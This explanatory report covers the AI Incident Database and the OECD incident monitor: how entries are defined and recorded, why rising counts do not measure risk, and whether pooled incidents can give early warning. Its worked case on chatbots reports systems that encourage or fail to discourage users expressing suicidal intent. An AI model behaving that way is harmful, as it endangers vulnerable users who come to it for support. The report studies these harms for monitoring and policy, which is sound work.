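# AI incident databases as indicators of society-wide risk: the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

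## What do the two databases record, and how does an event get in?

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an artificial intelligence system caused or allegedly caused harm. Typical entries concern a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, a facial recognition match that led police to arrest the wrong person, or a cloned voice that a fraudster used to get money from a parent. The AI Incident Database (AIID) went public in 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, or OECD monitor, in 2023. Both rely mainly on news. Human editors build the AIID one submission at a time, while language models sort the news for the OECD monitor every day. Researchers and policymakers count the entries in both, so they need to know what one entry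 represents.

### Origins

The idea of an incident database came from aviation. Aviation distinguishes accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns crew members while they fight it. Investigators examine these events and file their findings in a shared database so that others can fix a fault before it kills anyone. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2021) partly credits this practice with an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. That figure reflects all improvements to aircraft and training over half a century, so it is hard to say how much the database contributed.

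In late 2018, Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started the work that became the AIID, according to McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). Several people were already keeping lists of AI failures in Google Docs and on GitHub, and many of those lists went into the first dataset. McGregor also borrowed from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public computer security catalogue that gives every disclosed software flaw a number anyone can cite. The AIID numbers its incidents in the same way.

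The Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and non-profits, sponsored the AI Incident Database and launched it on 18 November 2020 with a post by McGregor, *When AI Systems Fail*. The database then held more than 1,000 reports. A report is a source document, usually a news article, and one incident can have many. Incident 3, on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, had 18. The database therefore held far fewer incidents than reports at launch.

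Ownership later passed to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit set up for the purpose. By March 2022, a fivefold increase in funding had allowed it to start recruiting its first staff, according to the AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022). It was fully staffed that July, and McGregor is now its executive director.

The OECD monitor grew out of an expert group on AI incidents that included the Responsible AI Collaborative. When the OECD announced the beta version, it promised that the monitor would provide real-time evidence for AI policy decisions and be a first step towards a common framework for reporting incidents.

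### What counts as an incident

For the AIID, an incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, spell out what the words mean in practice:

- *Alleged* means that a public source makes the claim. The editors do not rule on whether it is true, and they mark the doubt with words such as "reportedly".
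- *Implicated* means that the system played an important part in what happened. The editors' test is whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. Deliberate misuse passes this test, so a deepfake scam counts even if the software did exactly what its makers intended.
- *Near harm* means that something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not.

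The AIID puts dangers not tied to a specific event in a separate category, the "issue". It introduced the category in 2022 because a backlog of such material had built up in the review queue, as McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. For example, a paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack would be an issue.

The OECD settled its terms in May 2024, in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. An AI incident, in its usage, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm of one of four kinds:

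- injury or damage to the health of one or more people;
- disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet caused any of the same four harms.

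The AIID therefore files a near miss as an incident, while the OECD's wording would make it a hazard. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* does not always follow that wording. An entry dated 5 December 2026 describes how bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a romance scammer who had used AI-generated photographs. The machine-written explanation beside the entry labels the case an incident, even though it states that the harm "was narrowly averted."

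The larger difference is that the OECD monitor requires very little to log something as a hazard. On the same day, it logged a conference speech by the head of MI6 about catastrophic AI risks, and an item that covered both Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot and Chinese proposals on robot regulation. The day before, it had logged Tesla's stated goal of worldwide autonomous driving by 2027. AIID editors normally keep forecasts and general warnings out of the incident list. A hazard in the OECD monitor may thus be a danger that someone talked about in public, and the OECD itself describes the tool as an "automated media discourse monitor".

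### How an event enters the AIID

Anyone can submit a link through a web form. Most contributors submit articles about AI failures that they happen to read, while a few set up keyword alerts or search for cases, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The paper, which McGregor co-wrote, counts 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people and the rest from anonymous contributors. But the leaderboard on the AI Incident Database's *About* page credits 3,336 reports, more than half of the total, to the lead editor, Daniel Atherton. The page lists only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor.

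An editor first stores the source as a report, with its text, author and publication date. The editor then checks whether (1) there is a specific event, (2) an AI system can be identified, (3) the system helped to cause what happened, (4) there was harm or a credible near miss, and (5) the evidence is good enough to support a record. An article about hallucinations in general fails the first check, and a chatbot outage that merely annoyed people fails the fourth.

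If the submission passes, the editor searches the database for the same event using the names, places and court cases involved. If the event is already there, the editor adds the new source to the existing incident as another report. Otherwise, the editor opens a new incident with its own number, a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the system.

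The editor dates an incident by when the harm happened, wherever that can be established, but the incident's number reflects when the editor took up the case. Incident 1476, a wrongful arrest in Maryland after a facial recognition lead, happened in June 2021 and entered the database in mid-2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns that the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 partly reflect what the editors chose to research. They include a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton had gone back through the local press there.

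The editors add later developments, such as a lawsuit, a recall, a regulator's finding or an apology, to the original incident as further reports or recorded responses, so these don't increase the incident count. Repeated events are harder to classify. The editors may record a new event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a "variant" of a known incident, or give it its own full record if merging would hide something important. They may also file a whole campaign as one incident and a single episode within it as another.

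The AI Incident Database counts each incident as one, though incidents differ widely in scope. Incident 1118 covers years of North Korean operatives reportedly using AI-generated identities to get remote jobs at Western companies, and the database's *Large language model developers* page shows 41 reports under it. In Incident 1695, an AI note-taker reportedly inserted a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms into one Australian patient's medical record.

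### How an event enters the OECD monitor

No human editor appears in the procedure that the OECD has published for its monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out these steps:

1. **Collection.** Event Registry, a commercial news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters, which it calls events. The monitor retrieves events tagged with AI-related concepts such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". There are about 1,000 a day.
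2. **Sorting the events.** A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and throws out those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then classifies the remainder as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. **Checking the articles.** The models repeat the exercise on the text of each article in the cluster, and the most common label wins. Suppose the summary suggested an incident, but two of the three articles describe only a potential danger. The event becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies, the monitor drops the event.
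4. **Description.** Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in the country, type of harm, severity and people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the system picks by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. **Grouping.** The system converts the new summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the summaries already stored. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two such lists, which approaches 1 as they come to point the same way. The ten closest entries go to o3-mini, which decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it belongs with none, it becomes a new entry.

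The monitor runs this process daily on events that are one to four days old, and keeps adding articles to each event for four days after it happens. This catches the peak of the coverage, but the OECD acknowledges that the system is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events.

The monitor adopted this method in November 2024. Before then it used older machine learning techniques, and the OECD is still relabelling the earlier entries. Until it finishes, any graph that spans November 2024 combines results from two different methods. The method also seems to have changed since then. The explanations beside the December 2026 entries refer to "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", categories that are not in the published three-way scheme.

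The methodology page also gives two figures for the monitor's output, around 10 entries a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. The OECD listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was dated 29 September 2026, about 18,935 on 10 November and about 19,660 on 5 December. That is 1,669 more entries in 67 days, or roughly 25 a day. Relabelling old entries could account for some of the change, but 30 describes the present rate much better than 10, which may be left over from an earlier version.

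### One death, followed through both

In an invented case, a young man dies by suicide in March after months of conversation with a chatbot, and newspapers report the death that week. In June his parents sue the chatbot company, and newspapers report the lawsuit.

In the AIID, a reader submits one of the March articles and an editor opens an incident dated to the death. When someone submits a June article, the editor searches for the man's name or the chatbot's, finds the incident, and adds the article about the lawsuit as a second report. If nobody had submitted anything in March, the June article would have created the incident, and the editor would still have dated it to March. Incident 1783, a real record of the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, has the same structure. It is dated April 2026 and includes six reports and a description of the parents' lawsuit.

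The OECD monitor gathers the March articles into one entry and stops adding to it after four days. The June coverage reaches Event Registry as a new cluster, which the models label an incident because it involves a death and an AI system. Only the grouping step can now prevent a second entry, and it may do so if the March summary is among the ten closest and o3-mini matches the two as the same case. But a summary about a court filing can be quite different from one about a death. If the match fails, the monitor shows two incidents, one in March and one in June. A feature article in August about chatbots and suicide could produce a third.

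Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched the monitor for cases in the United States in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching incidents for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and "composite narratives", which are articles about a pattern rather than a single event. This is probably close to a worst case for the four-day window, because chatbot suicides attract long-running coverage and lawsuits. The monitor can also record duplicates on the same day. Two hazards dated 4 December 2026 describe Bitcoin's fall below $50,000 on fears that AI would break its cryptography.

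### How large they are

By Mengesha and colleagues' count, the AIID held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both have grown quickly since. The highest AIID incident number was 1697 by mid-September, according to the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page, and at least 1836 by late November. These numbers slightly overstate the size of the collection because editors retire the numbers of duplicate records. The monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December, more than ten times the AIID's total. Counting only incidents, the monitor was about six times as large as the AIID in spring.

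Some of that gap disappears when the records are checked and duplicates are merged. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled the two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, which people also curate by hand. They used language models to check whether each of the monitor's records involved actual harm to which an AI system had contributed, and then merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the two hand-curated collections and 6,129 from the monitor. The monitor had already listed 9,218 incidents by the spring, so at least a third of its incidents must have failed the check, merged with another record or fallen outside the study's dates. Even so, it contributed twice as many distinct events as the other two collections together.

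## Do rising counts mean that AI is doing more harm?

Both databases are growing quickly, but that alone does not show that AI is doing more harm. Counts can also rise because people use AI more, or because journalists and editors catch more of the harm that occurs. Neither database holds the information researchers need to tell these causes apart.

### What the counts show

The AIID held 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The yearly count stayed under 100 until 2022. Counts for past years keep changing because editors still add older cases. Editors have assigned incident numbers even faster in 2026. The first number added after the start of May was 1471 (Atherton, 2026), so by late November they had used at least 366 new numbers in under seven months.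 That is more than the total for 2025, although some of the numbers belong to events from earlier years.

The OECD monitor's monthly count of incidents, excluding hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. Stanford HAI plots this series from 2020, before the monitor changed its method in November 2024, so some of the rise may come from that change.

The OECD is less alarmed by the rise in its own count. In January, at the academic AI conference AAAI, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was growing but their share of all AI-related news events was steady. By December, the OECD had written on the monitor's front page that the share had fallen.

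The mix of harms has changed too. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some themes gain share over time, some lose it, and others come and go. A theme that loses share may still be getting more reports. If total coverage triples and a theme's share halves, reports on that theme rise by 50%.

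The AIID's records show more clearly how the mix of reported harms has changed. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort them by type of risk. MIT found that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that were not capable or robust enough fell. Generators of images, voices and video now account for about half of the reported incidents. Booth (2026) writes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME article, that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most frequently cited systems before 2023. Since then, incidents with deepfake video have outnumbered those with all three combined.

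Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 US crash reports for self-driving cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, using filings with the federal road safety regulator. Self-driving cars still fell in the AIID's ranking because deepfake incidents grew much faster.

### Why a count is not a risk

The number of entries in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded count = exposure × harm per use × reporting probability

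Exposure is how much opportunity for harm there is, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per use is how much harm comes from each unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in the database. An example with invented numbers shows how far the count can drift from the other quantities:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
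| Uses | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 6% | × 3 |
| Entries in the database | 20 | 90 | × 4.5 |

Entries rise 4.5-fold, but total harm rises only 1.5-fold and each use becomes half as dangerous. Someone who sees only the counts of 20 and 90 cannot infer these changes in harm, because the same counts would appear if use and reporting had stayed constant and each use had become 4.5 times as dangerous. In the OECD monitor, duplicate entries also affect the count.

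A constant reporting probability does not distort a trend, even if it is low. If a database records 2% of harms every year, its entries grow in proportion to total harm. But there are good reasons to think that the probability has changed. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects increased media scrutiny. The AIID's capacity has also changed. The organisation behind it became fully staffed in July 2022, ChatGPT came out that November, and yearly counts then grew steeply. It is hard to say how much of that growth is due to the staff, the press or the chatbots.

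The OECD divides the number of incidents by all AI news, which corrects for heavier news coverage of AI in general. If incident stories and other AI stories grow at the same rate, the share stays flat. But the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used, since it also grows with stock prices, product launches and political disputes. Suppose the 20 entries in the example came out of 1,000 AI news events, a share of 2%. If AI news then grows sixfold, the 90 entries of the second year make up 1.5% of it, so the share falls. If AI news only triples, the share rises to 3%, even though the harm is the same in both cases.

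The share can also fall because a harm is no longer newsworthy. Atherton worries about present harms becoming "part of the background noise", and the hundredth deepfake scam is less likely to get an article than the first.

### Which harms go missing

In Mengesha and colleagues' scheme, a harm must pass six filters before it becomes a database entry. The harm must be (1) detectable, and (2) someone must recognise AI as a cause. A record of it must (3) survive and (4) reach a person who reports it. The report must then be (5) picked up by the database and (6) judged to fit its definition of an incident. The losses compound, so if each filter let through half of what reached it, fewer than 2% of harms would become entries.

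A fatal crash of an autonomous car in the United States passes all six easily, because someone has died, the machine involved is obvious, and a regulator and many reporters look into it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this kind of case with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. The applicants see only a refusal. None of them can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

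Each filter has its own bias. On attribution, Booth reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, because coverage of a scam names the platform where it ran but rarely the tool that made it. Incidents in which nobody suspects AI are not submitted at all. On disclosure, Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. On capture, Stanford HAI describes the AIID's coverage as skewed towards English-language media and highly visible events. The OECD monitor covers news in many languages but misses anything no outlet has published. The OECD considers it likely that the monitor holds only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards.

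Both databases are worst at capturing harms that build up slowly, because they collect events. A gradual fall in demand for translators, for example, has no date and no single system behind it. MIT finds no more than three AIID incidents in any year in its category of socioeconomic and environmental harm, but such low counts cannot mean that AI has almost no effect on jobs or the environment. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the scale that the tracker uses to rate severity, warns that rating incidents one at a time misses diffuse harms such as labour displacement.

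Incident databases can also miss common harms. Surveys from 2005 to 2017, cited by Mengesha and colleagues, suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Even so, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints in 2025 of investment fraud that mentioned AI. The AIID had 21 entries for deepfake investment scams in the United States that year. Some of these cover whole campaigns, so the estimated number of victims across the 21 entries ranges from 23 to 970,166, which is too wide a range for measuring a trend. Booth quotes an estimate that people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, they would make over 160,000 in a day, more than any list of news events could record. Surveys and data from the platforms are better suited to measuring harms on this scale.

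### A remedy from epidemiology

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they track a disease without knowing how many people carry it or how many cases doctors miss. Following epidemiological practice, Mengesha and colleagues define a case before they start counting, and they estimate exposure separately from harm.

The method starts with a "monitoring question" that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted and the timeframe. For self-driving cars, the question is how many crashes with injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. Writing out the question forces an analyst to decide what to count. If many entries in a database match only part of the question, the question is probably too narrow.

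The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are insufficient, asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. An incident database provides only a lower bound, since the true harm cannot be less than the recorded harm.

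Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in harm per use. The two directions together place the question in one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalating | up | up | investigate urgently, possibly regulate |
| Mitigating | up | down | keep watching in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | down | up | protect those still exposed |
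| Receding | down | down | continue what works |

The analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to every estimate to allow for error. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. A program draws thousands of sets of possible values and classifies each set by trajectory, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. It reports a weight for each trajectory and one for "unclassifiable", which grows when the draws differ in direction.

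The method is fairly convincing for self-driving cars, because operators must report crashes. Reports rose 1.9 times between 2024 and 2025, while estimated miles rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and the program gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%. The weak part is the mileage, which Mengesha and colleagues estimate for the whole industry from the miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator. They average two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%, but the second is its share of crash reports. Using either figure alone gives a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, so the rate falls in both cases.

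### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked case is harder. When US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many conversations does it encourage them or fail to discourage them? Most such conversations do not end in a death.

The databases' counts differ widely. Matches in the OECD monitor rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but these reduced to one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Matches in the AIID rose from two to 12 over the same period. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were accounts of a wider pattern. Two of those accounts raised the estimated number of harmful events above 10,000.

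Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimates from other figures:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, some 18% of them in the United States. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI sites gives 34 million US weekly users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. **Exposure.** OpenAI stated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and both years, that gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
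3. **Harm.** OpenAI also published how often successive models gave undesired answers in tests. Mengesha and colleagues put the rate at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The harmful conversations then come to 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per use fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. The monitor's raw matches, by contrast, rose nearly tenfold.

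The estimated fall in harm per use comes almost entirely from improvement in OpenAI's own test scores. The number of users enters both the harm estimate and the exposure estimate, so it mostly cancels when one is divided by the other. That leaves the rate of undesired answers in the tests, which fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% when averaged over the conversations of 2025. The tests used "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, but the rate for those could still have fallen.

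Applying the scores to other companies is a bigger leap. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, and Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, whose chatbots play personas and tend to agree with the user, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. Such services are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases. If these services' chatbots did not improve as ChatGPT did, the answer for teenagers alone might be "escalating". Even if "mitigating" is correct, the estimate still has 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

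### Where the method abstains

Three of the five worked cases are unclassifiable, including deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose by about half, from 48,000 to 73,000, but nobody knows how many people received a scam attempt and ignored it. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would make the case "mitigating", but they leave it unclassified because this is only a guess.

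A flat count can also mislead, as wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches show. The AIID had six entries on such arrests for 2022 and six for 2024, but the estimated number of arrests behind them rose from six to between 15 and 71. It is just as unclear how often police run facial recognition searches, because there is no systematic inventory of those by state and local police, who run most of them.

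The third case is AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In a yearly dataset from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisations that supply the data change from year to year, no source lists AI-enabled attacks separately, and attackers do not announce their failed attempts. But financial firms must disclose breaches to government authorities, so officials who can see those filings might be able to answer the question.

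## Can pooled incident data give early warning of society-wide risk?

A society-wide risk builds up across many systems and users, so the people involved in any one case may not notice it. Pooling cases in a database could reveal the pattern, but this gives early warning only if the pattern appears while there is still time to act. Several groups have asked governments to build monitoring for this, and one team has used methods from disease surveillance to test whether AIID records can support such monitoring. In that test, the records barely tracked the official count of self-driving car collisions, and the team identified a turning point in deepfake incidents only years afterwards.

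### The case for watching incidents

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure both what AI systems can do and what effects they have. The paper argued that governments lack information detailed and timely enough to keep up with AI. Without it, companies could deploy harmful technology and officials would have no tools to respond.

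*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments link different kinds of information about AI systems already in use, both to each other and to specific measures against risk. Civil society groups with limited capacity now do most of the monitoring, and AI companies have little incentive to share what they know. For example, the estimates for chatbots and self-harm depended on figures that only OpenAI could supply.

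In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, Bommasani, Singer and other academics (2025) similarly recommend a system for reporting harms that occur after a model's release, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent all of them. They expect existing regulators could act on many of the reports without new AI-specific powers.

Some researchers think tests of individual models miss too much. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. The harms occurred most often alongside misuse, weak governance or problems in the setting where people used the system, rather than model defects. In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, school students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had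 never used the app, so controls on their use of it could not have protected them.

Jiao and colleagues still consider model tests necessary. Their findings on causes are tentative because the coders agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong. They also report that harm to one child often occurs alongside harm to the wider population, but their coding scheme calls for a population-level harm in every incident, so this result was almost inevitable.

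### Do grave harms have smaller forerunners?

Using incident data as a warning assumes that smaller incidents come before large harms. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), who tested the AIID in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, suggest that every serious incident "may have antecedents in lower severity incidents."

*The Closing Window* (2026) addresses cases where waiting for precursor incidents could be too slow. It argues that governments must know when to restrain AI development before anyone builds a system that is catastrophically dangerous or can automate AI research. Otherwise a company could train and release such a model without officials knowing it existed. The paper therefore recommends that developers report capabilities and hardware stockpiles as well as incidents. It acknowledges that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities, so tracking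 capabilities does not guarantee a warning either.

Insurers have a related problem, because they normally set prices from past losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that AI changes too fast for this, and that losses may also come all at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could hit many businesses together.

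The risk of many firms failing at once is hard to see in incident data. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI agents and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, a database receives about ten incidents a year, and analysts can track changes in that number. Now suppose all 1,000 firms depend on one provider, whose model fails once a century on average. The long-run average is still ten incidents a year, but the database could stay empty for decades and then receive 1,000 in a day.

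Trout and colleagues recommend catastrophe modelling, in which analysts describe scenarios such as the failure of a shared provider and estimate the losses before one happens. Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to use modelling, simulation and adversarial testing alongside observed harms. Incident data seem better suited to harms that spread case by case, such as deepfake fraud. Public health methods were designed for harms of this kind.

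### Six phases of a harm

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on case counts that they knew to be incomplete. Many sorted the epidemic into phases, such as acceleration or decline, and tied their measures to the phase. Abraham and colleagues, who include the AIID's founder, McGregor, propose six phases for a type of AI harm:

1. **No evidenced occurrence.** Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
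2. **Rare occurrence.** Incidents appear sporadically. This is meant to be the early-warning stage.
3. **Rapid expansion, unmitigated.** Incidents grow faster than use of the system.
4. **Endemic, unmitigated.** Incidents settle at a persistently high rate.
5. **Endemic, mitigated.** Incidents continue, but safeguards have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. **Rare, mitigated.** Incidents are infrequent and mild.

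A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working. Regulators might only monitor harms in the first two phases, but investigate immediately when a harm is expanding or is endemic without mitigation.

The method tries to correct the monthly count for reporting delay, exposure and media attention before assigning a phase. It estimates how many recent incidents have not yet been reported and scales up the latest months to match. It then divides by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, and uses Google search volume to estimate how much of a rise comes from public interest in the subject. Fixed rules assign a phase based on the level of the corrected series and its slope over three months.

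The delay correction matters most for early warning because the newest months are the least complete. In the deepfake data, the method multiplies the latest month's count by up to five. It also assumes that reports arrive quickly. Half of the deepfake incidents since 2021 had a delay of one day or less, but that figure probably measures the time until an article appeared, not until an editor added the case. In early 2026, Atherton was still adding Croatian deepfake scams from 2023 and 2024 that the AIID had missed.

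### The test on self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues treated these reports as the best available record of what happened, and compared them month by month with the self-driving car incidents in the AIID.

The Pearson correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring the correlation shows that a linear relationship accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in either series. Shifting the series by up to six months, to allow for a lag between collisions and news coverage, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

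The team also assigned phases to each series separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, where chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa (κ) expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Part of this poor score was unavoidable, because 46 of the 85 months compared could not match. The AIID had no incidents in those months, which put them in the first phase, and California's series could never be in that phase because it had at least one collision every month. Among the other 39 months, 13 matched, against about eight expected by chance. That agreement is better than one would expect from the kappa, but still weak.

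A third comparison used an algorithm that looks for shifts in the average level of a series. It found five shifts in the California data and three in the AIID data. Only two shifts appeared in both, in February 2021 and November 2024. In October 2023 the operator Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month, and this fell to almost none. AIID incidents rose slightly over the following six months, so anyone relying on the AIID alone could have thought that the danger was growing. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a spike in media coverage.

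However, the two series measure different things. California's covers collisions in one state, however minor, while the AIID's covers several jurisdictions and includes near misses, software faults and Tesla cars with a human driver in charge. Of the three incidents highest on the paper's severity scale, one concerns the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. A fairer test would compare only collisions of driverless cars in California. The months compared are also unclear, because the paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85.

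Under the phase rules, no month can qualify as "rare occurrence" for self-driving cars, although that phase is meant to give the early warning. The AIID averaged about 0.6 self-driving car incidents a month, so a single incident puts a month above average. The rules are also sensitive to one threshold, and lowering it below 0.5 standard deviations moves 26 months from "mitigated" to "unmitigated". The paper lists this threshold as 0.3, but its published totals match 0.5.

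Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone are not enough and that experts should interpret the records. To demonstrate this, they excluded Tesla cars and incidents outside California, read the remaining reports, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022, and the Cruise dragging incident in October 2023. They say this approach recovers two of the most important shifts in the data.

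This expert reading makes better sense of the records than the algorithm did, but it is not an independent test. Abraham and colleagues describe no blinding, had the California data, and did not convene the outside expert panel they recommend. The last two dates they identified came about six months and two months after the closest shifts in the California series, which were in December 2021 and August 2023. They also acknowledge that their dates mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

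### Deepfakes, in hindsight

No official record of deepfakes exists for comparison. Abraham and colleagues used 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used the stars, or bookmarks, that users had given to eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub as a stand-in for exposure, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. They then used a regression to predict monthly incidents and looked for shifts in the gap between actual and predicted numbers.

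The main result is a break in March 2022, before the raw count surged in 2023. The gap then stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. This would have been a useful early warning if an analyst could have seen it at the time.

But the team found the break in hindsight, using a regression shaped by three and a half years of later data. Editors may also have added some of the 2022 incidents long after they happened. To show that the method gives early warning, someone would have to rerun it with only the records available at the end of each month and see when the break first appears.

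The date also depends on the settings. In the paper's checks on its exposure measure, the main break falls in February 2022 or September 2021. When the algorithm is allowed to find more breaks, the high period starts only in January 2023, and the lead over the raw count largely disappears.

GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure. They record interest among people who use GitHub, but a scammer may use a commercial app or software that someone else has set up. The regression also includes its own growth trend, so the gap shows how far incidents departed from a fitted curve rather than how much harm deepfakes did.

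Abraham and colleagues' explanation for the break is also doubtful. They link it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their appendix they describe Roop as the tool that triggered "the 2023 viral explosion", which came after the break.

They also report that a TikTok policy change in August 2020 reduced the risk. At that time the AIID held about one deepfake incident for every three or four months. The test compared the three months before the change with the three months after, so one incident more or less could have produced the effect.

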